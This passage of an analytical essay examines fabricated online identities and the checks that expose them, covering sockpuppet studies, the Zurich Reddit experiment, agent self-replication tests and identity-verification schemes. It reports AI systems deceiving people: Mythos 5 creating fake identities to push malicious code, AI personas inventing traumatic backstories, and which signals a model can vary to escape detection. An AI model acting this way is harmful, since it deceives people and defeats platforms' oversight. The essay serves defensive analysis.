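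The check returned accurate information about somebody else, because the applicant had given the stolen identity of a real American. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The applicant had supplied it himself, so matching it to his face showed only that the man in the interviews was the man who had applied, not that the identity was his.

His behaviour after he was hired gave him away. On the evening of 15 July, KnowBe4's security software detected someone loading malware onto the laptop the company had sent him. When staff asked what was happening, he said he was fixing a problem with his router, then stopped responding. They cut the laptop off within half an hour, and the company said it had lost no data. A worker who wanted only the salary would not have set off that alarm and might have stayed much longer.

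Many employers have hired people who used stolen identities, as the prosecution of Christina Chapman showed. Chapman kept company laptops at her Arizona home so that North Korean workers overseas appeared to be working from the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities to get work at 309 American companies and two foreign ones, and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

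On average, each stolen identity was used at four or five companies and brought in about $250,000. Even a carefully built persona costs almost nothing compared with that, so cheaper writing would hardly have changed whether the scheme was profitable. The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, and about two-thirds of that time was before ChatGPT existed.

In both cases the identity was real, and the employer failed to establish that it belonged to the applicant. The impostors may have chosen to steal identities because some checks do catch invented ones. An American employer reports wages to the tax authorities under the worker's name and Social Security number, and a background check searches for records under that name. A wholly invented person would probably cause a mismatch somewhere. A stolen identity matches because the records are real, and asking the issuer to confirm them would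 only make the impostor more credible.

An impostor using a stolen identity still needs a false trail, because the real American's records may show no career in software. The automated résumés that OpenAI reported, in schemes that resembled North Korea's, supplied such careers. The operators had previously used OpenAI's models to write, one at a time, fictional employment histories at well-known companies.

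Some applicants also used ChatGPT to answer application questions, complete coding assignments and suggest replies during interviews. A live technical interview is less useful for exposing a false career if the applicant is reading out a model's answers.

People still did important parts of the work. The operators recruited contractors to make the applications, and sought people in the United States to receive company laptops, much as Chapman had. OpenAI could not determine where the operators were or whether any of them got a job. Its findings are good evidence that applying under a false history takes less work with AI, but they can't show that employers have become easier to fool. The operators also took a risk by using the models at every stage, because OpenAI could see the whole process and pass what it learned to other companies.

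Expert networks, which arrange paid conversations between investors and specialists, face the same problem. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that investors want to speak to almost anybody who knows about AI, and that this demand has attracted impostors. The networks have added extra screening, as well as identity checks that include questions meant to trip up an AI avatar.

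A passport check can establish an expert's name but not her expertise. A real person could pass the check and then use a chatbot to answer questions. An expert network may also have less chance than an employer to correct a mistake, because KnowBe4 could monitor its employee's laptop, while a network may have only a single conversation with the expert.

### Can an agent pass a KYC check alone?

People ran all of these schemes. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests what agents can do without help. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself and keep running, including getting money and computing power. Some tasks involve simulated identity checks, because banks and other companies check their customers.

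The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent computers from simulated providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Identity checks were therefore among the obstacles that an agent working alone could not reliably get past at that time.

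The scoring was generous to the models, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. Whether a real bank would be as generous matters a great deal. If an applicant passes each check with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least one of *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt is independent, an applicant who passes one check in ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one account from ten banks. An agent can make the attempts with little effort, as the operators of the false columnists could with their pitches. But if the banks share what they learn about rejected applicants, the attempts are not independent, and nine failures could make the tenth attempt hopeless.

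Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models. The institute reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tasks had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. But that rate is an average over many skills, so it could rise a lot without any improvement at passing identity checks. In one of the more recent security tests, Mythos 5 failed to get even an email address, which is much easier to obtain than a bank account.

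An agent with a willing human partner doesn't have to pass the check. The partner can open the account with his own passport and face, then let the agent use it. The bank will have correctly identified its customer, a real person it can hold responsible, but it won't know who or what is operating the account.

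## How are fabricated trails found out?

Discussion sites have long had the same difficulty knowing who operates an account, so studies of their sockpuppets are a good source on what reveals a false identity.

### What links two accounts

In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied nine communities that used the commenting service Disqus, including those of CNN, Breitbart and NPR. Disqus gave them 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million users, with an anonymised internet address for each post. They counted an account as a sockpuppet if its owner had another account, whether or not the owner was pretending to be two people.

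Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets, so the researchers had to find them first. They assumed that two accounts had the same owner if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. They ignored the most heavily used addresses, because a whole country's traffic can pass through one. This left 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

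Two accounts with the same owner (sockpuppets) posted together in 6.57 threads and cast 9.35 votes on each other's posts on average, compared with 0.33 threads and 0.40 votes for two ordinary users. They also wrote more like each other than like an ordinary user, but sockpuppets as a group were hard to distinguish from ordinary users by their prose. For example, the word "I" made up 7.6 per cent of sockpuppets' words and 7.4 per cent of ordinary users' words.

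Owners took more care to vary what other users could see. The public display names on an owner's accounts were 25 per cent more similar than expected by chance, while the private email addresses were 50 per cent more similar.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a program to recognise sockpuppets. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sockpuppet above a randomly chosen ordinary account, so guessing scores 0.5. The program scored 0.68 when it classified accounts one at a time, and 0.91 when it was given a known sockpuppet and had to pick out its partner.

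An editor or recruiter usually has one stranger to judge and no known fake to compare her with. Only the platform can compare all its accounts and see their addresses and emails.

Even the 0.91 probably overstates how well the method works. If an owner never used the same address twice, the data would not have labelled their accounts as sockpuppets. The program also relied heavily on how often two accounts commented together, which is close to the rule used to select the pairs.

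### Which signals a language model can change

A language model can vary anything that depends on writing. It can give each persona its own vocabulary, sentence length and opinions, and software can post at any hour. The model can also stage arguments between personas, though people already did that. About 10 per cent of the Disqus sockpuppets argued against their partners.

Shared infrastructure is harder to vary, because a model can't create a second phone number or internet connection by generating text. The operator has to pay for each one, and a single shared item may link several personas. Creation dates are even harder to vary. The Badani network set up its two websites on the same day and couldn't change those dates by editing the sites later.

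The hardest pattern for an operator to hide is who supports whom, because sockpuppets exist to provide support. The fake identities that Mythos 5 created in the UK security test all pressed one maintainer to approve one change. If each had asked for something different, there would have been no pressure. Unrelated activity can dilute the pattern, but the accounts still have to make the same request when the operator uses them.

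This doesn't help with a persona that works alone. If an invented columnist sends her own pitches and never interacts with the operator's other personas, there is no partner to find.

### Four months on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran solitary personas like these from November 2024 to March 2025. They used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to the team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 replies to each post and another model chose the best. A researcher reviewed every comment, so the models were not working alone.

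Many of the comments included an invented personal history. The forum's moderators listed some of them in an announcement preserved as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the number of comments as 1,783, while the archive that the moderators released contains 1,532. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive and found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity for the writer. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, such as a bad week in hospital, which a sceptical reader could not look up as they could a counsellor's licence. Only 4 per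 cent appealed to credentials.

The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. They had little chance to notice a pattern, since the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads and the accounts rarely appeared together. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of how well other users have received someone's comments, so part of each persona's trail was real approval from strangers.

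No user or moderator uncovered the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum on 26 April, more than five months after the first comments.

The researchers argued that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that its importance justified breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the team, without consulting its ethics commission again, had replaced the arguments the commission authorised with replies tailored to each user's inferred age, ethnicity and politics.

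Outside researchers mostly sided with the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

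404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the commission had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. In one prompt, the team falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. They have since apologised, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

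The researchers had a point about disclosure, because people who are told which accounts are artificial can't show whether they would have noticed on their own. But the researchers could have asked the moderators first, and warned users that some accounts might be artificial without naming them. That would have measured how well people spot artificial accounts when they know there may be some, which is probably what a platform most needs to know.

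### Can software find accounts that agents run?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect detection to get harder. Existing methods generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. They use unlikely agreement as a sign of coordination, whereas C. I. Lewis took it as a sign of truth because he assumed that the witnesses had not conferred.

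The paper defines a swarm as a set of agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common aim, vary their tone and content, adapt to responses and need little human oversight. A detector that looks for copied text or synchronised posting could miss such a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for unusual coordination, submit to outside audits, and test their detectors on simulated swarms.

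They concede that real movements also act in bursts. Fifty residents who write to their council about the same road in the same week look coordinated because they are. An operator could also train a swarm to imitate such a movement, so the aim is to make attacks harder and discovery more likely, not to catch everything. Their argument is a forecast, and they tested no detector. But they define the agents as sharing an aim, so convergence on one request should remain visible.

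Reddit's handling of the Zurich accounts is the closest thing to such a test. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34, or 62 per cent. The moderators' announcement confirms that the other 13 were still active in late April. Reddit's top lawyer said the company did not know about the experiment until it was over, so its systems apparently caught many of the accounts without help.

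Reddit has not explained how its systems detected the 21 accounts. They may have used something as ordinary as a pattern of sign-ups. We also don't know how many honest accounts the same systems removed. Without that number, we can't judge how well they distinguish fake accounts from honest ones, since a filter that deleted every new account would have caught all 34.

Software that judges only the text seems less promising. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments, and one of them could reliably recognise text from only one language model, GPT-4o. Even a perfect text detector would not show whether a real person is behind a trail, since many real people have a model tidy their prose.

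### Agents that connect accounts to people

Language models can also help the people who investigate false accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an agent to search the web and identify the person.

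The agent identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent (its recall). Of the answers it gave, 90 per cent were right (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4 and could replace hours of an investigator's work.

In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 per cent precision, their system found 45.1 per cent of the owners, while an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. They also split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and had the system match them, which resembles linking a banned user's new account to the old one. It matched about a third at the same precision.

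It did much worse with less information. When the only clues were opinions about films, its recall at 99 per cent precision fell to 2.8 per cent.

A platform that used this method to look for sockpuppets would face another difficulty, because most accounts have no hidden partner. Lermen and colleagues express precision as:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a partner. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of accounts without a partner that the system matches to an account.

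Suppose T is 0.45 and M and F are both 0.005. If every account has a partner, precision is 99 per cent. But in the Disqus data, only about one account in 800 was a sockpuppet. At that rate, precision falls to 10 per cent, so nine in ten accusations are false.

The system can avoid this by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it could keep 90 per cent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9 per cent of the matches. An investigator would get some good leads but miss most sockpuppets.

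The method should work best against human operators, who accidentally reveal the same home town or hobby under several names. An agent can invent different details for each persona, so there may be no true details to reveal. Lermen and colleagues did not test the method on invented people.

If the agent can't find a person behind a profile, that is only weak evidence that the profile is fake. The agent gave no answer for about a quarter of the 338 real users, so even if it never named anyone for an invented profile, it would give no answer only about four times as often for fakes as for real people. The real users in the test had also published links to their own names. People who value their privacy would be harder to find, so they would come under suspicion more often.

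The agent is a greater threat to honest anonymous users when it succeeds. In another test, it appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them. Whistleblowers and abuse survivors rely on this kind of search being difficult, but a government or a stalker can run one for a few dollars as easily as a platform can. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block these searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

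Having two accounts is not a sign of bad faith, either. In about 30 per cent of the Disqus groups that Kumar and colleagues classified, the display names were nearly identical, so the owners do not seem to have been pretending to be different people. Others may keep a separate account to ask about an illness. Someone who writes truthfully about her life is easier to trace than an invented persona, which has no real life to describe, so the method may expose honest people more often than impostors.

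### What exposed the known cases

The table compares the main cases so far and adds one more, the Social Research Center. It presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America, but OpenAI concluded that Russian operatives ran it. Antoniuk reports that it had recruited local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith without knowing who employed them. A checker who phoned one of them would have reached a genuine researcher.

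| Case | What exposed it | Who could have seen this |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Goldiee | People she cited denied speaking to her | Anyone who contacted them |
| Robin Sage | Her inventor revealed the experiment | A few contacts, who had asked around |
| Badani network | Reporters traced a persona's stolen photographs | Anyone who searched for the pictures |
| Zhemao | A novelist followed up a footnote | Any reader |
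| Bogus Bylines | OpenAI found the operators using ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI found its promoters using ChatGPT | OpenAI, or anyone who wrote to its listed experts |
| Social Research Center | OpenAI found its operators using ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Doctors in advertisements | Reporters analysed 30,000 advertisements | Anyone with enough time |
| KnowBe4's engineer | He loaded malware onto a company laptop | His employer |
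| Mythos 5's fake identities | Somebody publicly challenged the malicious code | Anyone who read the code |
| Iranian agent-run accounts | Platforms and US intelligence detected them; the method is not public | Platforms and intelligence agencies |
| Zurich personas | The researchers told the moderators | Reddit, in part |

Goldiee and Zhemao were found out when somebody checked particular claims against a source outside their control. In three other cases, the evidence came from OpenAI's records, which editors cannot consult. As far as anyone has reported, none of these cases was discovered because a reader recognised machine-written prose.

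### Why takedowns can't give a success rate

The table includes only cases that were discovered. If investigators expose 40 false trails, there may be 50 in total, with 20 per cent undetected, or 5,000, with more than 99 per cent undetected. We can't tell from the 40 cases which total is closer. A rise in takedowns is also ambiguous, because it may mean more forgery or better detection.

The exposed cases are probably not typical either. OpenAI's records don't cover operators who run their own copies of free models, as CopyCop's operators apparently do. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that operators rarely stick to one platform and may use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of an operation.

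A trail may also have worked before it was exposed. The operators of Bogus Bylines got almost 100 articles accepted and circulated before OpenAI reported them. Takedowns can therefore prove that false trails get past real checks, but not how often this happens.

A test with planted fakes, like the Government Accountability Office's 20 insurance applicants, can measure the detection rate. The Zurich experiment was accidentally such a test, but 34 accounts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if Reddit's systems judged each account independently, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 45 and 76 per cent. A newspaper group could run a larger test by sending pitches from invented writers to its own editors, with their general consent, and withdrawing any they accept so that readers aren't deceived.

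An audit would estimate how many of a publication's accepted writers are invented. The auditor would draw a random sample of these writers and check each one far more thoroughly than the editors did. If the auditor finds no fakes among *n* writers, the true share of fakes is probably below 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence, provided that the check catches the fakes that the editors missed. For a sample of 1,000, that limit is about 0.3 per cent.

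Companies could also estimate the number of unseen operations by comparing their lists. If one company finds *a* operations, another finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the total is roughly:

a × b / c

If one list has 40 operations, the other has 30, and 12 are on both, the estimated total is 100, of which the companies have found 58. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Brandt wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies already do, and these reports could supply the lists.

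The formula assumes that the companies search independently, but they don't. Meta removed accounts linked to the Burke Institute after reviewing information from OpenAI. Tips like that put more operations on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. To correct for this, each company would have to record which operations it had found before the other company told it about them.

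## Which checks stay expensive to fake, and whom do they burden?

Outsiders usually exposed false trails by comparing a claim with something the operator didn't control. The table orders these checks by what a forger would have to control to pass them.

| Check | What a forger would have to control | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact somebody through an independent channel | The person who answers, or the number the checker finds | Anyone |
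| Ask the body that keeps a record | The record, or the identity of somebody already in it | Anyone for public registers; only certain firms for others |
| Look for a date that an outsider fixed | A site or account that is already old | Anyone |
| Require the applicant to attend in person | A willing person with suitable documents | Anyone near enough |
| Ask for a cryptographic credential | The issuer, or a holder willing to lend | Services set up to accept it |

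### A number the applicant did not supply

If an applicant gives a former manager's phone number, calling it shows only that someone at that number will vouch for her. The check is much stronger if the employer looks up the company's main number independently, asks for the manager by name, and asks about the applicant. This is called out-of-band contact because it uses a different channel from the one the claim arrived on. An impostor would need an accomplice inside the company, and an AI agent's ability to write well doesn't provide one.

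Calls and emails like these exposed Goldiee and showed that three of the Burke Institute's listed experts had never heard of the institute. These cases don't show how often this works, because a call that wrongly reassured someone would probably have gone unreported.

It also matters whom the checker reaches. A manager can truthfully confirm that Jane Smith worked for her even if the applicant is an impostor using Smith's name. The checker would catch this by reaching Smith through the company and asking whether she applied. A similar check would probably have exposed the North Korean engineer at KnowBe4, who was using a real American's identity. But a call doesn't help if the forger owns the organisation, as with a purchased news site, or has planted the phone number that the checker finds.

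Calling an employer takes the checker a few minutes, but it may burden the applicant more. She could lose her job if the checker calls her current employer, and if her old employer has closed, there may be nobody to call.

### Asking whoever keeps the record

An impostor would have to corrupt the licensing body to add an invented doctor to a professional register. Using a listed doctor's name is far easier, because many registers are public. A checker who finds a match therefore still has to find out whether that doctor is the person writing.

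GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) describes a more direct check that American banks can use. The US Social Security Administration launched the service, eCBSV, in 2020 to combat synthetic identities. With an applicant's written consent, a bank sends her name, date of birth and Social Security number. eCBSV returns "Yes" if all three match the agency's records and "No" if they don't, with a warning if the number's holder has died.

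An honest applicant may get a "No" if she has changed her surname or the bank has mistyped her details. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 applicants are synthetic, and the service returns "No" for 95 of them and for 3 per cent of the honest applicants. The bank gets 95 correct warnings and 297 false ones, so about three-quarters of the applicants who get a "No" are honest.

Ten of the 16 companies that GAO interviewed said that the bare "No" made the service less useful, and one had cut back its use to avoid turning away legitimate customers. Some wanted to know which detail had failed to match, but officials replied that a fraudster could use that information to adjust his details until they passed. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration nevertheless promised to work on more informative answers and to cut annual fees by about a quarter (*Social Security Announces Cost Reduction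 and Enhancements Plan*, 2025).

There is no good measure of how much fraud eCBSV has prevented. GAO found that the Social Security Administration had set no performance measures for it and had stopped tracking its target for the number of users. A Federal Register notice puts the service's cost at about $66.5 million through fiscal year 2024 and bases the fees on 20 participating companies, though one company may run checks for many banks.

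A stolen identity will also get a "Yes". The Social Security Administration charges $2.25 a request for a related service that background-check companies use, and warns that the service "does not verify an individual's identity".

The UK's company register was a much weaker source until recently, because Companies House, which runs it, published what people filed without verifying it. The register listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader as directors, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). Before the reform, 29 per cent of Which? members surveyed for the consumer group's *Getting Companies House in order* wrongly thought that Companies House checked directors' identity documents.

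Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking up the role, while existing directors had up to a year. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of live companies had complied after a year, and that verification had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Companies House says directors can verify for free on a government website, usually within minutes, with a passport, a driving licence or answers to security questions. They can also verify through an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

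Those figures show that most companies complied and that the data improved, but they don't show how many false directors the checks stopped. Neither do the first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a court fined three directors between £80 and £307 that September. All three were real people. Two had verified late, and the third had let one of them continue as a director before verifying.

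Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* looks for false directors in the filings of more than 3 million companies. It found 33,675 overdue companies with at least one director who showed no sign of having verified their identity. Some may be invented or impersonated, as Shareflo suspects, but others may have abandoned a failing business.

Graham Barrow, a specialist in company fraud, warned a UK Parliament committee that verification was "not going to be a panacea". He said a company can open a bank account within minutes of joining the register, and a stolen identity will then go through the standard credit checks. He knew of companies that had registered, opened an account and emptied an £8,000 overdraft within 24 hours.

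Agents who verify directors are another weak point. They are legally accountable for their checks and risk prosecution if they fall short, according to *Companies House identity verification*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA. But a few dishonest intermediaries can do a lot of harm. Wilkins Southworth's *Companies House* reports evidence given to MPs that five illegal company service providers had set up 12,000 illegal companies between them. That evidence was about creating companies, not verifying directors, but both depend on honest intermediaries.

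The register can also fail. Between October 2025 and March 2026, a software defect let logged-in users see directors' home addresses and file changes, including changes of director, without a company's consent. Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) reports very few cases of misuse, but anyone who consulted the register in those months relied on a record that unauthorised users could alter.

### Dates that somebody else fixed

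A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, copies pages and records when it copied them. A site's owner can put any date on an article but can't change the date of the archive's copy. If a copy from 2019 shows a writer's name on a newspaper's staff page, an impostor who began faking an identity in 2026 did not put it there.

The archive's date shows when a page existed but not whether its content was true. CopyCop's idle news sites, for example, may by now have genuine archived copies more than a year old.

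Bought web addresses and accounts weaken this check because their age doesn't show how long the current user has had them. Archived copies may reveal that a website was bought, since the older ones will show a travel agency or a different blogger. A bought social media account is harder to spot because the new owner can often change the display name and delete the old posts, leaving little except the year it was opened. A checker should look for an old copy that names the person, and give hardly any weight to the age of an account or web address alone.

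Archives miss many pages, so finding nothing is weak evidence of a fake. An editor who insisted on an old archived copy would turn away beginners and people who have changed their names, some of whom may have had old pages removed to escape a violent former partner.

### Turning up in person

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, define three levels of assurance about who somebody is. At the lowest, the provider confirms that the claimed identity exists and takes some steps to link it to the applicant. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter verification. A provider can meet it by comparing biometrics such as the applicant's face, by a non-biometric method, or by using digital evidence. At the highest level, a trained agent must attend an on-site session with the applicant, and the provider collects a biometric.

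According to a NIST presentation, the guidelines also introduce controls against deepfakes and against injection, in which an attacker feeds the software false video in place of the camera's picture. Applicants can't substitute a video for themselves when they appear in person at an office.

Requiring attendance also removes most of the savings from running many personas at once. An operator with a hundred personas would need a hundred appearances, and if the provider compares biometrics, he can't keep sending the same accomplice. If each accomplice charged $200, a price invented for illustration, the earlier estimate for a hundred personas would rise from about $44,000 to $64,000. That might make a scheme to sell articles unprofitable, but it would make little difference to one like Christina Chapman's, in which each stolen identity brought in about $250,000.

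The guidelines set requirements and don't measure how many impostors get past them. An impostor may bribe an agent, and a real person acting for somebody else will pass at any level.

### Credentials that a forger can't write

A cryptographic credential is a statement that an issuer has signed with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but a forger can't produce it without the secret key, however good their language model is.

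The EU Digital Identity Wallet will put such credentials on people's phones. A holder could, for example, prove that she is over 18 without showing her whole passport. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer at least one wallet, and banks and public services will have to accept wallets by mid-2027. Use is voluntary and generally free, and other kinds of electronic identity remain available, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information authority, RIA.

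The EUDI wallet is too new for anyone to know whether it stops impostors. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that in early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency knew of no wallet in use or certified. Richard Esplin of Dock Labs, a digital identity company, predicted in Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026* that some countries would have a basic wallet by the deadline while others would still be running pilots.

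A personhood credential shows that its holder is a person but, unlike a passport, not which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements in *Personhood credentials*. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and it must be impossible for anyone, including the issuer, to trace a credential's use or link the holder's accounts on different services.

It may seem impossible to limit people to one credential without tracking them. But the issuer only needs to know who has received a credential, not where they use it. One way to arrange this is as follows:

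1. A woman proves to the issuer that she is eligible, perhaps with her tax number. The issuer records that she has had her credential, so she can't get a second.
2. Her phone picks a secret number, *s*. The issuer signs it without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper.
3. When she joins a service, *v*, her phone calculates a pseudonym, *P = F(s, v)*. *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work back from the result to *s*.
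4. Her phone sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that *P* comes from a number the issuer signed, without revealing the number or the signature.

If she tries to open a second account on the same service, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so the service can refuse her. On another service she gets a pseudonym that looks unrelated. The issuer never saw *s*, so it can't calculate either pseudonym.

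World ID, which is already in use, also aims to give each person a single credential. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before, as *BioBind* (2026) describes.

Personhood credentials provide the central authority that Douceur thought necessary to prevent a Sybil attack. If every publication had required one from the same issuer and checked for repeated pseudonyms among its own contributors, an operator would have needed a different person for each columnist he placed at the same publication. But he could still have used one person's credential for columnists at different publications, because the pseudonyms don't match across services. A personhood credential also doesn't verify a career, so a real person could use one and invent the rest.

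The main weakness is that holders can lend their credentials. *zk-X509* (2026) notes that no cryptography can stop a willing holder from letting someone else use a credential, though legal liability and keys that can't leave a smart card make lending less attractive. World ID can check the holder's face on her phone, but someone paid to lend a credential could also agree to show her face. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise says that the guarantees hold only as far as holders can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Someone who lends her credential can't then open her own account on the same service, but she may not want one.

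A banned user could also return by reporting a lost phone if the replacement credential contains a new secret number, because that gives its holder new pseudonyms everywhere. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) recommends planning for malicious users when credentials need replacing, and for the chance that cancelling a credential reveals private information.

A corrupt issuer would be worse, because anyone who controlled its secret key could sign credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy protections meant for honest holders would make those fake credentials hard to trace. *ShadowPath* (2026), which proposes a private way to check whether a credential is still valid, acknowledges a similar drawback in that the issuer would have no record of those checks to consult in a fraud investigation.

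### Honest people on the wrong side of a check

Stricter checks exclude people who can't supply what the checks require. Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* lists common reasons why the UK government's website rejects directors, including foreign documents it doesn't recognise and faults in its app. Wallets may create other barriers. *ShadowPath* warns that people with weak devices, expensive internet connections or accessibility needs could be delayed or excluded.

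NIST requires providers to have a procedure for making exceptions. Its guidelines allow trained referees to decide difficult cases and other people to vouch for an applicant. This should help a homeless applicant with no passport, but impostors can exploit such procedures too, as two of GAO's invented insurance applicants did. A provider that tightens the procedure to stop impostors will turn away some of the people it was meant to help.

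Supporters of stricter checks can also argue that fraud falls hardest on vulnerable people. CDIA, a trade body for companies that handle consumer data, quotes the US law behind eCBSV, which says that synthetic identity fraud disproportionately affects minors and recent immigrants. That is a good reason to protect their Social Security numbers. But recent immigrants may also be more likely to have names that different offices have spelled differently, so the same check that could protect them from fraud could also lead a lender to reject their loan applications.

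Effective identity checks pose a greater risk to dissidents and whistleblowers. If an editor keeps a copy of a source's passport, a court order or a burglary could expose the source. Unlinkable credentials are the best protection because they leave less to expose. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) sets out the most important property here, which is that an issuer should be unable to tell where somebody uses a credential.

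Real systems may not fully achieve this. In the design that *Clear Human Web* (2026) analyses, a phone has to collect new proofs from the issuer now and then. The issuer sees who collects them and when, so it can narrow down who visited a website by comparing times with that site. If the issuer is the state, a dissident has reason to worry. In March 2026 the privacy groups EDRi and epicenter.works complained that draft EU rules weakened the wallet's protection against tracing and required facial biometrics, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Credentials also can't hide clues in what a person writes, and Lermen and colleagues' agent used such clues to identify people from their posts.

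An issuer that can refuse or cancel credentials also has power over who takes part. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. That helps only if services accept them all. Somebody could also collect a credential from each issuer unless the issuers share a list of who already has one. A shared list would restore the limit of one per person, but whoever kept it would have much of the power that having several issuers was supposed to spread.

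Adler and colleagues also argue that, without personhood credentials, institutions might turn to worse measures, such as tying people's legal names to everything they do online. That danger is real, but the credentials don't remove it. A service could ask for both a credential and a legal name, and people would find it hard to refuse a voluntary wallet if most services came to expect one.

### An editor and an unknown nurse

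Suppose an editor receives a column about unsafe staffing from someone who says she is a nurse at a named hospital. A five-minute web search finds a profile and two earlier articles. To see what further checks would add, imagine 100 contributors with equally convincing trails (all numbers here are invented). Eighty are honest, 12 have made up a nurse, and eight are using a real nurse's name, so the odds that a contributor is honest are 4 to 1.

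The editor first looks for the name on the nursing register, which takes three minutes. She finds 78 of the honest nurses but misses the other two because they recently changed their names. She also finds all eight borrowed names and one invented nurse whose name matches a real nurse's. The odds improve to 78:9, or about 8.7:1.

Next the editor calls the hospital on a number from the health service's own directory, asks for the nurse, and asks her whether she wrote the column. This takes the editor ten minutes, plus perhaps two days of waiting. Sixty-six honest nurses confirm that they wrote theirs. Of the nine impostors, one has an accomplice at the hospital and passes the check. The odds that the writer is honest are now 66:1.

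The two checks take 13 minutes for one column but would take about 19 and a half hours for all 100 contributors, so the editor would do better to run them only on columns she wants to publish. They would also exclude 14 of the 80 honest nurses, including 12 who couldn't be reached at work or didn't dare to talk there.

One of those 12 may have the most important story, because a nurse who reports unsafe staffing could lose her job if her manager learns of the call. The editor can avoid saying why she is calling, or offer to meet the nurse away from the hospital and check her ID without copying it. The meeting could take an afternoon, which a magazine might spare for a major article but a daily opinion page could not for every column.
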